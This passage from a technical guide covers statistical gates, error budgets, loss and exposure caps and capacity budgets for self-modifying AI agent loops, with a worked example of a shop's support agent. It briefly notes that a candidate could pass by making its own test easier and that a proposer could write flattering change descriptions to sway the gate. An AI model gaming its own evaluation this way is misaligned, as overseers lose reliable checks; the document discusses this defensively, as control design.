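charge = α/(R + 1),

where α_max is a fixed cap on the level of any one test. The gate subtracts the charge from B whether or not it promotes the candidate.

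To see why this keeps the rate at or below q, suppose the next promotion is false. The run will then have at least R + 1 promotions, so this mistake adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of false promotions. The chance of the mistake is at most α, so on average it adds at most α/(R + 1), which is the charge. The charges total at most q, so the expected share is also at most q.

In the main experiments, q was 30% and a run had 30 rounds. If the gate divides the budget evenly, each test uses one percentage point. The first test has a level of 1%, so the candidate's wealth must reach 100. After four promotions, the same one point allows a level of 5%, which lowers the threshold to 20. After nine, it allows a level of 10% and a threshold of 10, unless the cap is lower.

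This creates an incentive to pad the count with trivial promotions. Nine of them would make the next test ten times as lenient, and TRUST's tolerance lets candidates with no real advantage pass. A team using a rule like TRUST's could avoid this by counting only benchmarks, as Feng and colleagues do in their ratios.

### A language model that sets the spending

TRUST doesn't have to divide the allowed error evenly among tests. Before each test, a language model reads the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds, then rates the change on safety, compliance with the required format, and three other criteria. The gate turns the ratings into a multiplier for ρ and keeps the result between a fixed minimum and maximum. This makes the test more lenient for promising changes and stricter for doubtful ones.

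Poor judgments by the model can't break the overall limit, because the model receives no data from the test that is about to begin and the gate can't allocate more than the remaining budget. A proposer that learned to write flattering descriptions of its changes could cause the gate to waste the budget on poor candidates, but the bound on the false evolution rate would still hold.

Gao and colleagues describe a question-answering run in which the agent started with a planted instruction to use only the first title it saw. In round 2, the proposer suggested splitting complicated questions into parts but left that instruction in place. The language model recommended using very little of the allowed error, and the gate rejected the change. Given the same evidence, a version of TRUST with a fixed multiplier promoted the change. The run with the language model later produced a better change and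 finished with 47.2%, compared with 44.0% for the fixed-multiplier run.

Over five runs, the average final score was 44.9% with the language model and 43.8% without it. Each average has a standard error of more than a point, so the experiment doesn't show that the model helped.

### How TRUST compares with the other gates

Averaged over three sets of tasks and two language models, with five runs of each combination, the gates performed as follows:

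| Gate | Promotions without improvement | Largest drop, in points | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 45.59% | 4.963 | 23.6 |
| PACE, separate 5% tests | 1.1% | 0.01 | 22.4 |
| SGM with Hoeffding's bound | 0% | 0 | 2.8 |
| SGM with a Bernstein bound | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 0.047 | 24.8 |

TRUST cut the false evolution rate from 45.59% to 2.78% and the largest drop from 4.963 points to 0.047. Both rates count every promotion that failed to improve the score on 300 test cases. TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the correction for reused data is large enough, then on average at most 30% of promotions lose ten points or more.

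In the question-answering setting, raising the budget q from 10% to 30% increased the average gain from 6.8 to 11.6 points, but at 50% the gain was 11.3 points. At 50%, 18% of promotions also brought no improvement, and the largest drop rose to 1.1 points.

### Do the tests need a shared budget?

ZayxShawn argues that correction across rounds is unnecessary and too cautious because PACE already limits the error of each decision. ZayxShawn acknowledges, however, that the expected number of false promotions can still grow by up to α for each useless candidate. Wu and colleagues consider this growth unacceptable when each accepted change carries over into later versions, so they limit the chance of even one false promotion. Gao and colleagues take a middle position and limit the rate of false promotions.

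The evidence from short runs supports the view that dividing the allowed error is unnecessary. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reported averages and standard errors imply that only one of PACE's 30 runs contained a promotion without improvement. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, separate tests kept the share of faulty runs below 4%. But these runs lasted only 30 or 40 rounds, and a test with few observations or few checks errs less often than its limit allows.

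ZayxShawn's own results are less favourable. In the experiment with no large improvement to find, a version of the gate with false-discovery correction promoted nothing in nine runs, while PACE made two promotions, both apparently false. Two faulty runs in nine are too few to estimate a rate, but they don't support the claim that correction is unnecessary.

The evidence that the corrected gate is "too cautious" comes from the experiment with one planted improvement, which the gate missed in all three runs at an α of 0.01. With only 20 test questions, the corrected gate gained 41 points on average, compared with 58 for PACE. The caution may come from the particular correction used. The improvement was worth about 57 points, so on 40 questions the candidate might win about 23 and lose none. At PACE's stake of 0.5, that would bring the wealth to about 11,200. If test k were allowed an error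 of δ/[k(k + 1)], with the same total of 0.01, this would be enough to promote the candidate at any of the first ten tests.

Gao and colleagues' two SGM gates together promoted only three candidates in 60 runs, mainly because of their statistical bound. With 40 cases, Hoeffding's bound required an average gain of about 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last. PACE could promote a candidate that won eight cases and tied the rest, a gain of at most 20 points. Gao and colleagues also conclude from the SGM result that limits on the whole run are conservative in practice, but the gates' total error budget was 50%. That gave the first test a level of 12.5% and the second 6.3%, both more lenient than PACE's 5%. A fair comparison would have given the SGM gates a betting test too.

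TRUST's advantage over PACE has a similar problem, because TRUST tolerated losses of up to ten points and PACE tolerated none. In the question-answering setting, PACE gained 10.2 points with no false promotions. TRUST gained 11.6 points with its ten-point margin and nothing without it. At a level of 1%, TRUST's mixture of stakes needs eleven straight wins, which is hard to achieve with 40 cases, while PACE needs eight. So TRUST's higher gains probably came from the tolerance, and dividing the error budget made promotion harder, at least early in the run.

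No experiment here isolates the effect of a shared budget over hundreds of tests, where it should matter most. The expected error counts still support using one in a loop like the shop's. Even if the true error rate of each test were only 1%, the shop should expect one false promotion in 100 tests of useless candidates. Dividing a 5% budget equally among the 100 tests would reduce the expected number to 0.05 at most, but would require about two and a half times as much data per candidate.

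The shop can make a different choice for each kind of change. It could reserve a 5% budget for changes to the refund tool and allow ten tests a quarter at 0.5% each. A candidate with a 60% win rate would then need about 1,550 conversations, so all ten tests would use about a sixth of the quarter's supply. For changes to wording, which staff can easily undo, separate 5% tests are probably enough. If the shop runs 60 of those a quarter, it should plan for up to three false promotions.

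## Cap accumulated loss, drift and exposure

An error budget limits how often the shop promotes a candidate that its rules should have blocked, but not the damage that the rules allow. If a noninferiority test lets each promotion lose up to one point, 20 correct promotions could lose up to 20 points in total without any mistake appearing in the ledger.

The shop can limit this damage by capping the total loss measured from a fixed version. It can also cap how many customers depend on changes too new for their faults to have appeared.

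### Bio-creep

Bio-creep can occur in a series of noninferiority trials when each newly approved drug becomes the comparison for the next. Feng and colleagues think the risk is greater for medical software than for drugs, because manufacturers can change software quickly and study earlier results before proposing the next version.

Requiring every update to improve something doesn't prevent bio-creep. Suppose one update to a diagnostic program lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update improves one endpoint and stays within a five-point margin on the other, but after both updates, sensitivity and specificity are each 1.25 points lower than at the start.

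Feng and colleagues simulated these updates for a program that sorts patients into two groups. They compared several approval policies, all with a five-point margin on each endpoint:

- **No updates:** keep the first version for good.
- **Every update:** approve whatever the manufacturer proposes.
- **Original version:** test each update against the first version, at a 5% error level.
- **Latest version:** test each update against the most recently approved version, also at 5%.
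- **Limited count:** test each update against every version approved so far, and hold the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points.
- **Limited ratios:** make the same comparisons, but allow more error as the program sets new benchmarks.

The first simulation used the alternating updates above for 200 time points. The second lasted 100 time points and was more realistic. The proposed versions improved for 15 time points, then alternately got worse and better for ten at a time. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with these average results:

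| Policy | Gradual decline: versions approved | Final sensitivity | Ups and downs: versions approved | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 1.0 | 78.8% | 1.0 | 69.7% |
| Every update | Not reported | Not reported | 99.0 | 71.1% |
| Original version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Latest version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| Limited count | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| Limited ratios | 1.9 | 77.7% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

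Specificity was always within about half a point of sensitivity. In the first simulation, the latest-version policy lost about seven points on both endpoints, even though the proposed updates met its standard. The other tests approved about one update and then mostly stopped, because the second update was worse than the original on both endpoints.

In the second simulation, the original-version policy kept approving updates during the declines because, once the program had improved, even a much worse update could still beat the first version. At its worst, the policy averaged 6.3 bad approvals in a window of 15 time points. The latest-version policy averaged 0.02 and finished five points higher.

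The two policies with error control avoided both problems because they compared each update with all earlier approved versions. These extra comparisons don't require a larger error allowance, because the policies test the update against the oldest version first and stop at the first failure. A bad update can be approved only if it passes the first test it should fail, and the chance of that is no more than the error level of one test.

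However, the protection slowed improvement. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained the program on a growing set of patients, and all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95% to 96%. But average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under the two policies with error control, 84.0% under the latest-version policy and 92.2% when every update was approved. When nearly all proposed updates are improvements, strict approval mainly delays them.

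Error control also failed when the ranking of versions kept changing. In that simulation, each update was worse than the approved version on average but looked better at certain times. The limited-count policy finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the first version gave 77.3%. A shop could have the same problem if it tested a candidate during a sale and promoted it for the rest of the year.

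### Measure losses from a version that doesn't change

A loss cap limits how much worse successive promotions may make the system in total, measured from a fixed reference version. Say the shop chooses the version live on 1 January, which resolves 80% of conversations, and sets a cap of two percentage points. It then promotes a candidate only if there is good evidence that the candidate's resolution rate is no more than two points below the January version's.

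This prevents a slow decline to 60%, but it allows the agent to lose everything it has gained since January. If the resolution rate rises to 90% and then falls to 79%, the agent is still within the cap. The shop should therefore also compare candidates with its latest benchmark (the last version to pass a superiority test). It shouldn't use the highest-scoring version instead, because that version's score probably includes some luck, and good candidates would fail against it.

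Comparing a candidate with the incumbent still helps detect a sudden fault. Requiring the candidate to pass more tests can't increase the chance of a false promotion, but it increases the chance of rejecting a good candidate.

The shop could enforce the cap by counting the full margin allowed for each promotion against it. With a one-point margin and a two-point cap, that would permit only two promotions, even if neither caused any loss. Comparing the candidate directly with the January version wastes less of the cap. If the two are equally good but get different results on 30% of conversations, the shop needs about 4,600 conversations for an 80% chance of showing, at a 5% error level, that the loss is below two points. It has 90,000 conversations a quarter, enough to run this test every week but not for every candidate. Between weekly tests, it could count the full margin for each promotion,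 then replace those amounts with the loss measured in the next test.

The current version and the January version must handle the same recent conversations. Comparing this month's score with the one recorded in January would mix the effect of the promotions with any change in customers. The shop also has to keep the January version working, including its language model and tools. Each comparison with the reference can be wrong, so the shop has to record the comparison's error level in the ledger, as it does for any other test.

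### The two-gate rule

A loss cap limits how much worse the agent can get. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives a rule intended to guarantee that the agent improves. A harness is everything around the language model that the loop can edit, such as prompts, tools and code. The theory separates the tasks that the current agent fails from the retained tasks, which it already handles. An agent's results can vary from run to run, so one task can count partly towards both groups.

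Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate and L the candidate's improvement on failed tasks, measured in points of the overall score. Let D be the average size of the change on retained tasks, counting both gains and losses as positive. In the worst case, all the changes on retained tasks are losses, so

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

The rule estimates all three quantities. The first gate requires the estimate of L to be at least τ, and the second requires the estimate of D to be at most δ. If the estimates may be wrong by as much as ε_L, ε_D and ε_Z, the guaranteed gain is

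Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D),

where Z is the estimated failure rate. The rule promotes the candidate only if it passes both gates and Δ is above zero.

Suppose the support agent fails 20% of conversations. The shop requires L to be at least 5 points, allows D to be at most 3, and knows each estimate to within one point. The guaranteed gain is

0.05 − 0.01 − (0.81 × 0.04) = 0.0076,

or 0.76 points. To earn that guarantee, a candidate has to fix about a quarter of the conversations that the incumbent fails. Candidate 140 wouldn't pass. It failed 28 of the 324 conversations that the incumbent resolved, so D is 8.6 points if these results are taken as exact.

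Estimates this precise can require a very large number of runs. To illustrate the rule, the paper plots a case with 20,000 runs of each version on each of up to 3,000 tasks, which would take up to 120 million runs. A second rule in the paper counts only the losses on retained tasks. It can accept candidates that the two-gate rule rejects, but it also needs precise estimates.

The paper's experiment on data-science programming problems is limited evidence for the approach. Of 288 proposed changes, about 95 met the target in a separate audit, but the validation step accepted only two because it had just 48 tasks for judging each change. The target was also very loose, requiring a gain of 5 points on failed tasks and allowing an average change of 50 points on retained ones. By the theory's formula, meeting it guarantees an overall gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

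### How the guaranteed gains add up

Each promotion under the two-gate rule has its own guaranteed gain, and these gains add up over a run:

final score − first score ≥ sum of Δ over all promotions.

The statement holds with probability at least 1 − β, where β is the total chance that any step's guarantee fails. As with an error budget, the steps don't have to be independent. Ten promotions with a guaranteed gain of 0.76 points each would raise the shop's resolution rate by at least 7.6 points.

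The sum can also reveal a mistake. An agent that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, so it can't have more than 26 promotions that each add at least 0.76 points. If the ledger shows a 27th, at least one of the guarantees was wrong.

The guarantee weakens when the tasks change. The theory measures drift as the smallest share of tasks that must change to turn one period's mix into the next, and subtracts that share from the guarantee every period. If the shop's mix of conversations changes by 1% a week, the deduction over a thirteen-week quarter is 13 points. The guarantee for ten promotions then drops from a gain of 7.6 points to a possible loss of 5.4. This is a worst case, because most changes in the mix would affect the score less.

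### Why a rising average can hide many losses

The two-gate rule protects the average, but some customers can still get worse results. Suppose each promotion adds 5 points to the resolution rate by fixing failed conversations, but lowers the rate by 20 points for a tenth of the kinds of conversation the agent already handled. Retained conversations lose only 2 points on average, so each promotion can pass. After three promotions that affect different kinds of conversation, the overall rate has risen by about 10 points, but it has fallen by 20 points for about 30% of the kinds the agent originally handled.

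To track this, the theory adds up the average size of the change on each task at every promotion. If J is the first version's score, the total is at most

(1 − J) + sum of (Z − τ + ε_L) + 2 × sum of (1 − Z)(δ + ε_D),

where both sums run over the promotions. In the shop's case, if the failure rate stays near 20%, the bound starts at 20 points and grows by 22.4 with each promotion. It is 87 points after three promotions and 110 after four. No task can end up more than 100 points from where it started, so from the fourth promotion the bound says nothing about how different the current agent is from the first one. Most of the growth comes from failed tasks, because the first gate limits only their net improvement. A candidate can fix many of them while making others worse.

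A limit on average change protects small groups least. If the limit across retained conversations is δ, a group that makes up a share w of those conversations can change by up to δ/w. With a limit of 3 points, a group with a 5% share could lose 60 points. A group with a share of 3% or less, which at the shop could be everyone who pays by gift card, could go from complete success to complete failure.

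The theory also includes a stricter limit on the average change among the most affected tasks. Applying it to the most affected 5% protects every group of at least that size, but in the worst case needs about 20 times as much data. The shop could use less data by setting a separate loss cap for each group it is worried about. If gift-card customers account for 2% of conversations, the shop gets 1,800 of their conversations a quarter. Ruling out a five-point loss takes about 420 of these if the two versions are equally good and differ on 17% of them. That is three weeks of data, so the shop could check this group about four times a quarter.

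### Limit how many customers depend on new changes

An exposure cap limits how much use may depend on recently promoted changes, and for how long. It can limit the number of promotions per week or the share of traffic on new versions, or set a minimum time before full release.

Suppose a promotion has a 2% chance of containing a defect, and staff find defects after three days. The expected harm is

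chance of a defect × days until staff find it × share of traffic.

At 5% of traffic, the expected exposure is 0.02 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.003 full-traffic days. At full release it is 0.06. The shop handles about 1,000 conversations a day, so the expected number of conversations with a defective version is 3 at 5% of traffic and 60 at full release. If the version is defective, the numbers are 150 and 3,000.

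The low share has to last longer than it takes to find a defect. If the shop moves to full release after two days, a defect that staff find on the third day affects 100 conversations at the low share and another 1,000 after full release. The expected harm is then 0.022 full-traffic days, about seven times as much as if the shop had waited.

The calculation also assumes that finding a defect takes a fixed time, as it might if the finance team compares refunds with bank records every three days. Staff may instead notice a defect only after enough customers complain. If that takes 3,000 conversations, they will notice it after three days at full traffic or 60 days at 5%, and the defect will affect the same number of customers either way. A limited release therefore works best alongside checks that don't depend on volume, such as a daily review of every refund the new version pays.

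Even a week at 5% is too short to find rare faults. It covers about 350 conversations, which gives a 97% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that affects one conversation in 100, but only a 30% chance for a fault that affects one in 1,000.

The number of promotions matters because trials overlap. If the gate promoted all 15 or so candidates each week, and each spent a week with its own 5% of customers, about three quarters of customers would be using a new version. Capping that share at 20% lets the shop try four at a time, or 52 a quarter. The shop would also have to test the changes together before merging them, because each was tested without the others.

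### Let the results set the size of the release

A fixed 5% may be too much for a risky change and too little for a safe one. Li, Mao and Bojinov, in *Balance Risk and Reward* (2023), give an algorithm that adjusts the share at each stage. The team first sets a budget for the total harm to customers who receive the new version and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The algorithm then works as follows:

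1. Divide the acceptable chance among the stages. For ten equal stages and a total of 5%, each stage gets about 0.51%.
2. Use the results so far to estimate the average outcome under each version, with the uncertainty in each estimate.
3. Calculate how the total harm could turn out if the next stage gave the new version to m customers.
4. Choose the largest m that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within the stage's allowance, up to half of the customers. If no number is small enough, give the new version to nobody.
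5. Run the stage and return to step 2.

The harm has to be estimated because each customer receives only one version, and nobody sees what would have happened with the other. If outcomes are roughly normal, the condition for the first stage is

m × e − z × √(m²u² + mv²) ≥ −budget.

Here e is the expected effect per customer, u is the uncertainty about that effect, v is how much individual results vary, and z depends on the stage's allowance. Suppose the shop has a budget of €1,000 and expects no effect, with u at €2 and v at €20. For an allowance of 0.51%, z is 2.57, so the new version can go to about 150 of the first day's 1,000 customers. If the two versions look equal after that day, it can go to about 180 customers on the second. Clear evidence of a benefit would speed up the release.

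The team can also reserve part of the risk budget for later stages. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, a feature started out harmful and improved over time. Reserving some of the budget made the later release faster, because some was still left when the feature became beneficial.

They also applied the algorithm to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual users from summary statistics. LinkedIn's data scientists had no stated budget, but their schedule roughly matched the one the algorithm produced when given a budget of 1,500 units, a 1% chance of exceeding it and tighter limits in the early stages. A company could therefore use its past releases to work out how much risk it has been accepting. The LinkedIn feature did at least as well as the old version on average at every stage, so the example doesn't show how well the algorithm stops a harmful release.

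Li and colleagues tested that protection in 5,000 simulated releases for each of several types of outcome, with a 5% limit on the chance of exceeding the budget. Between 1.2% and 1.5% of releases exceeded the budget when the feature's effect stayed constant, but 18.28% did when the effect got worse at every stage. The algorithm uses past results to predict the next stage, so it always underestimated the harm when the effect was worsening.

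Candidate 140 could follow the same pattern if fraudulent refund requests increase as word spreads. For a change like this, the shop should also set a fixed maximum share of customers, however good the early results look. The algorithm stops at half of the customers, so full release needs a separate decision.

### Which cap binds first

Suppose the shop allows 0.1 full-traffic days of expected harm a quarter. At 0.003 per promotion, that is enough for 33 promotions, provided staff find defects while each change is still at 5% of traffic. At 0.06, it is enough for only one. Together with the other limits, the shop has:

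| Limit | Setting | What makes it bind first |
|---|---|---|
| Loss cap | 2 points below the January version | Many promotions that each lose a little |
| Group loss cap | 5 points for gift-card customers | Gains for most customers and losses for a few |
| Exposure cap | 20% of customers on versions less than a week old | Good candidates arriving faster than trials finish |
| Expected harm | 0.1 full-traffic days a quarter | Defects that are common or slow to find |

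If the shop divides a 5% error budget equally among its tests, it has enough data for about 45 tests a quarter. At a 40% pass rate, that yields 18 promotions, so the error budget binds before the exposure cap or the harm allowance. If each test instead has its own 5% error rate, the shop can test about 100 candidates a quarter. About 40 would pass, but the harm allowance limits promotions to 33. The exposure cap of four promotions a week, or 52 a quarter, would still bind in any week when more than four candidates passed.

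The shop can reach the loss cap much sooner. If it promotes four cost-saving changes a week and they lose 0.2 points each on average, the accumulated loss reaches two points after ten promotions, in the third week. The exposure cap allows at most four promotions a week, which slows the loop but doesn't stop the losses from adding up. Ten promotions would use less than a third of the harm allowance.

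### Harm that arrives late or never shows

All of these caps depend on someone finding the harm in time. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer that researchers check against diagnoses made within 30 months. If a manufacturer updated the test every week, it would release about 130 versions before it had complete results for the first. A loss cap based on those results would be years out of date. Doctors might also act on a test result in ways that could change the diagnosis used to judge the test.

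Customers at the shop might dispute a wrong charge with their bank 60 days later. If a new version runs at 5% of traffic for a week and then goes to everyone, a defect that causes wrong charges affects the equivalent of 53 days of full traffic before anyone notices. Releasing the version to everyone immediately would raise that to 60 days, so the trial week prevents only about a tenth of the harm. During those 60 days, at four promotions a week, the loop also adds about 34 more changes on top of the defective one. For changes that can cause late harm, the shop should keep the share of traffic low until the disputes have had time to arrive, and count the change as new until then.

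Some harm goes unrecorded. If the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger and neither of them reports it, neither the loss cap nor the release algorithm counts the harm. The algorithm may then expand the release because the record looks good. Feng's method, which limits average loss by letting a program decline to answer, has the same weakness, because it assumes that the correct answer eventually becomes available for every case in the monitoring data.

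The shop can find some of this harm by keeping 2% of customers on the January version and comparing them with other customers over several months. This could reveal effects that the resolution rate misses, such as customers who get an answer but don't buy again. With about 1,800 customers in that group and a repeat-purchase rate of around 40%, the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall. It would miss smaller effects, and those customers would go without any real improvements. The comparison wouldn't find a rare privacy leak either, so the shop still needs limits on what data the agent can reach.

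## Run the hard rules and the budgets together

A candidate at the shop must now satisfy the hard rules, pass a confirmation test that uses part of the error budget, and stay within the caps on loss and exposure. Running these checks in the right order removes most bad candidates before they use up fresh conversations or allowed error. Changes that pass every check separately can still do harm together, so the procedure also has to cover combinations.

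### The promotion procedure

Steps 3 and 4 follow the protocol by Wu and colleagues, and the others add the shop's remaining controls.

1. The shop checks the candidate against the hard rules and rejects it if it breaks one.
2. It compares the candidate with the incumbent on older conversations and drops it if it shows no sign of improvement.
3. It freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring method and the stopping rule. It then gives the test a number k and writes the charge α_k in the ledger.
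4. It runs the confirmation test on fresh conversations that the proposer has never had access to.
5. If the candidate passes, the shop checks whether promoting it would breach a loss cap or the exposure cap. If so, it holds the candidate.
6. It releases the candidate to a small share of customers, and to everyone if the trial finds no fault.
7. It completes the ledger entry with the result, the version now live and the budget left.

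The ledger should also list the candidates that fail in step 1 or 2, with the reason. Chen and colleagues point out that a sequence of such records can reveal drift caused by many local choices.

Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test's code and the ledger in a protected layer that candidates can't alter. Without that layer, a candidate could pass by making its own test easier.

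### Why the cheap checks come first

Suppose one check costs c₁ per candidate and rejects a share r₁, while another costs c₂ and rejects r₂, whichever goes first. Starting with the first check costs c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ per candidate on average. Starting with the second costs c₂ + (1 − r₂)c₁. The first check should therefore go first when

c₁/r₁ < c₂/r₂,

that is, when it costs less per rejection. With plausible figures for the shop, at five cents a conversation, the order is clear:

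| Check | Cost per candidate | Share rejected | Cost per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | €0.01 | 15% | €0.07 |
| Screening on 400 old conversations | €20 | 75% | €27 |
| Confirmation on 2,000 fresh conversations | €100 | 50% | €200 |
| Comparison with the January version on 4,600 conversations | €230 | 10% | €2,300 |

The shop can't run the last comparison for every candidate, so on most days it relies on the latest weekly result and the margins it has counted since. Staged release comes last because its mistakes reach customers. However, the shop can do the step 5 check for room under the exposure cap earlier, since it takes almost no effort. If four trials are already running, the shop should wait before it opens another test.

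The order matters even more when a test is a physical experiment. *RSI for Science*, a proposal for judging AI systems that do research, describes such tests as noisy, delayed, costly and sometimes destructive.

Checking that a candidate runs can remove a large share of candidates. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) analysed coding agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the agent edited itself, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, as did 75% on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. When the initial agent made all the edits instead, the shares were 33% and 23%. On SWE-bench, the initial agent's share fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. The shop's proposer is also a separate model that doesn't change along with the support agent, so more candidates may be broken as the support agent moves away from its original design.

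Early rejections save confirmation data because the shop runs fewer tests, and each test needs less data when it gets a larger share of the allowed error. If all 200 candidates went to confirmation with equal shares of a 5% error budget, a candidate with a 60% win rate would need about 2,420 conversations. If the rules and the screen cut the number of tests to 40, it would need about 1,950. Allowing that much data for every test would take 485,000 conversations for 200 tests and 78,000 for 40, and the shop has 90,000 a quarter.

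Rejected candidates can still take a lot of training to produce. In an earlier version of Wu and colleagues' image-classifier experiment, none of three candidates improved on the development images, so they stopped without opening a confirmation test. The attempt used 120 rounds of training but no confirmation data and none of the allowed error.

### A worked ledger

Suppose the shop starts a run with δ = 0.05 and the schedule α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)], and six candidates arrive.

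| Candidate | Result | Test | Wealth needed | Charge | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breaks a hard rule, rejected | None | – | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | Fails screening, dropped | None | – | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | Passes, promoted | 1 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| D | Fails the test | 2 | 120 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| E | Passes, held at a loss cap | 3 | 240 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 |
| F | D resubmitted, test in progress | 4 | 400 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

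The four tests, including the one still running for F, have used 0.04 of the budget, and 0.01 remains.

Change A would let the agent read customers' payment details. An exact check detects this, so A uses none of the risk budget, though a fallible detector would have required its own deduction. Change B uses none of the budget because it never reached a confirmation test.

If the shop had sent A and B to confirmation, C would have been the third test instead of the first. C would then have needed a wealth of 240 instead of 40, which takes about 1,600 conversations instead of 1,080 at a 60% win rate.

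E resolves more conversations than the incumbent overall, but fewer of those with customers who pay by gift card. Earlier promotions have lowered that group's resolution rate by three points since January. E would lower it by another three, and the cap for the group is five. The shop holds E because a later change might repair gift-card payments and make room for E under the cap. The charge stays because the shop may still promote E based on this test.

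F is D with a few words changed, so it needs a new test and a new charge. Its threshold is stricter than D's, and at a 60% win rate it needs about a quarter more data.

### Why the shop needs both controls

A rule that checks one candidate at a time can't limit the combined effect of many. In *HarnessX* (2026), a loop edited an agent that answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The agent's score peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and ended at 49.5%. Each edit had to pass a regression check, but the check counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. If an edit lowers the chance of success per attempt from 90% to 60%, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds falls only from 99% to 84%. The check will usually miss that decline, and the next edit can add to it.

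A loss cap measured from the round-4 version could have stopped the loop well before it lost 24 points, if the cap had used success rates rather than the two-attempt score. *HarnessX* instead recommends keeping separate variants of the agent for different kinds of task and testing each edit on the tasks it targets.

An overall gain can also hide such losses. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared 16 evolved agents with the agents they started from, running each task eight times. All 16 had gained the ability to solve some tasks and lost the ability to solve others. One agent's average success rate on banking tasks rose by 5.2 points, but it never solved ten tasks that the original had solved at least once.

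Making the rule for each candidate stricter is one way to prevent this, but it can reject the best candidates. Wang, Wang and colleagues replayed the decisions of the original gates, then applied a rule that required a higher average score and an average regression of no more than five points. The original gates had kept the best candidate in 15 of 16 sets, and the stricter rule kept it in only six. A cumulative cap can allow a useful candidate some losses as long as the total stays acceptable.

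The budget can't replace the hard rules either. Suppose the quarter is about to end with 0.01 of the budget left, and a manager suggests using it to promote A, which raised the resolution rate by four points. That 0.01 only covers the chance that a useless candidate passes by luck. It doesn't cover A's violation, because promoting A would certainly give the agent access to payment details.

Allowing the exchange would also reward the team for saving its budget to get exceptions. If the rule is out of date, the shop should change it for every candidate, in a separate decision that doesn't depend on the remaining budget.

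### Scientific CI/CD

*Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines the two kinds of control for agents that do scientific research. CI/CD stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery, the software practice of automatically testing and releasing small changes. A candidate has to pass three gates:

- The statistical gate uses e-values or similar measures on protected data, with an error budget.
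- The capacity gate puts a price on any expansion of the agent's model, tools, memory, data access or autonomy.
- The domain verifier checks scientific constraints and whether the evidence for each claim is traceable. It also checks calibration, meaning whether the agent's stated uncertainty matches how often it is right.

The first experiment ran the statistical gate on sequences of 200 proposed edits. Under naive repeated testing, 6.1% of promoted edits were harmful, compared with 0.008% under the gate. If 50 of the 200 edits were promoted, that would be about three harmful edits per sequence under naive testing and one in every 250 sequences under the gate.

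The shop can't credit the budget with the whole difference, because the comparison also replaces the naive test. In Wu and colleagues' numerical experiment, valid tests eliminated the observed mistakes even without a shared budget. A gate can also get a very low rate by promoting almost nothing, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of useful changes promoted.

In the second experiment, agents could keep choosing more complex polynomials to fit their data, and the capacity gate reduced overfitting. The third used a simulated laboratory for RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity. The domain verifier rejected harmful changes to the biomedical workflow that had passed mechanical or statistical checks. This result is the paper's best support for using both kinds of control, because a better test of the same score might have missed those changes.

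### Capacity budgets

The polynomial experiment resembles an example in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025). The learner in that example uses the sign of a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes. It may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever that improves its score. A polynomial of degree 19 can classify any 20 distinct points correctly, whatever their labels. Once the learner reaches that degree, a perfect score on 20 training points is no evidence that it has learned anything.

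The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the learner can have a general guarantee of learning from limited data only if the VC dimension of the whole set of models it could reach is capped.

Capping each edit separately isn't enough. A family of only one model has a VC dimension of zero. If every edit may choose a different model, each family's VC dimension is still zero, but the families together could contain every possible model.

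Their proposed gate requires two things. (It is also called Two-Gate, but it isn't the rule about failed and retained tasks.) Every reachable model must belong to a family chosen in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. The candidate's error on n validation examples must also be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the improvement wanted and, up to a constant factor,

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ))/n).

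With K = 20, δ = 0.05 and 2,000 examples, ε is about 11 points if that factor is one, so the candidate needs an observed gain of more than 21 points. With K = 200, it needs more than 63 points. In return, the gate can reuse the same validation data for any number of edits, as long as nobody uses those data to choose the family or the thresholds.

The shop couldn't use this formula directly. It has no practical way to calculate the VC dimension of everything its loop could build from a language model, prompts and tools, and the required gains would block almost every candidate. It can still set a rough capacity budget. For example, it could allow the agent 100 points in total and count 2 for each readable data field, 10 for each tool and 30 for each kind of action the agent may take without approval. The shop sets these point values by its own judgement, so the budget helps it review the agent's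 growth but offers no statistical guarantee.

Capacity can also be recovered, unlike the allowed error used by past tests. Removing a tool makes its 10 points available again. If the agent uses 85 points, a candidate that adds one tool fits, but one that adds a new unapproved action fits only if something else is removed first.

### Gates that miss the same faults

Suppose the screen and the confirmation test each miss 10% of harmful candidates. If their misses were independent, only 1% would get past both. But both replay conversations, and suppose neither set includes customers who pay by gift card. If 8% of harmful candidates break only gift-card payments, both gates miss all of those. Each gate then misses about 2% of the other harmful candidates, so the total that gets past both is

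0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 8%.

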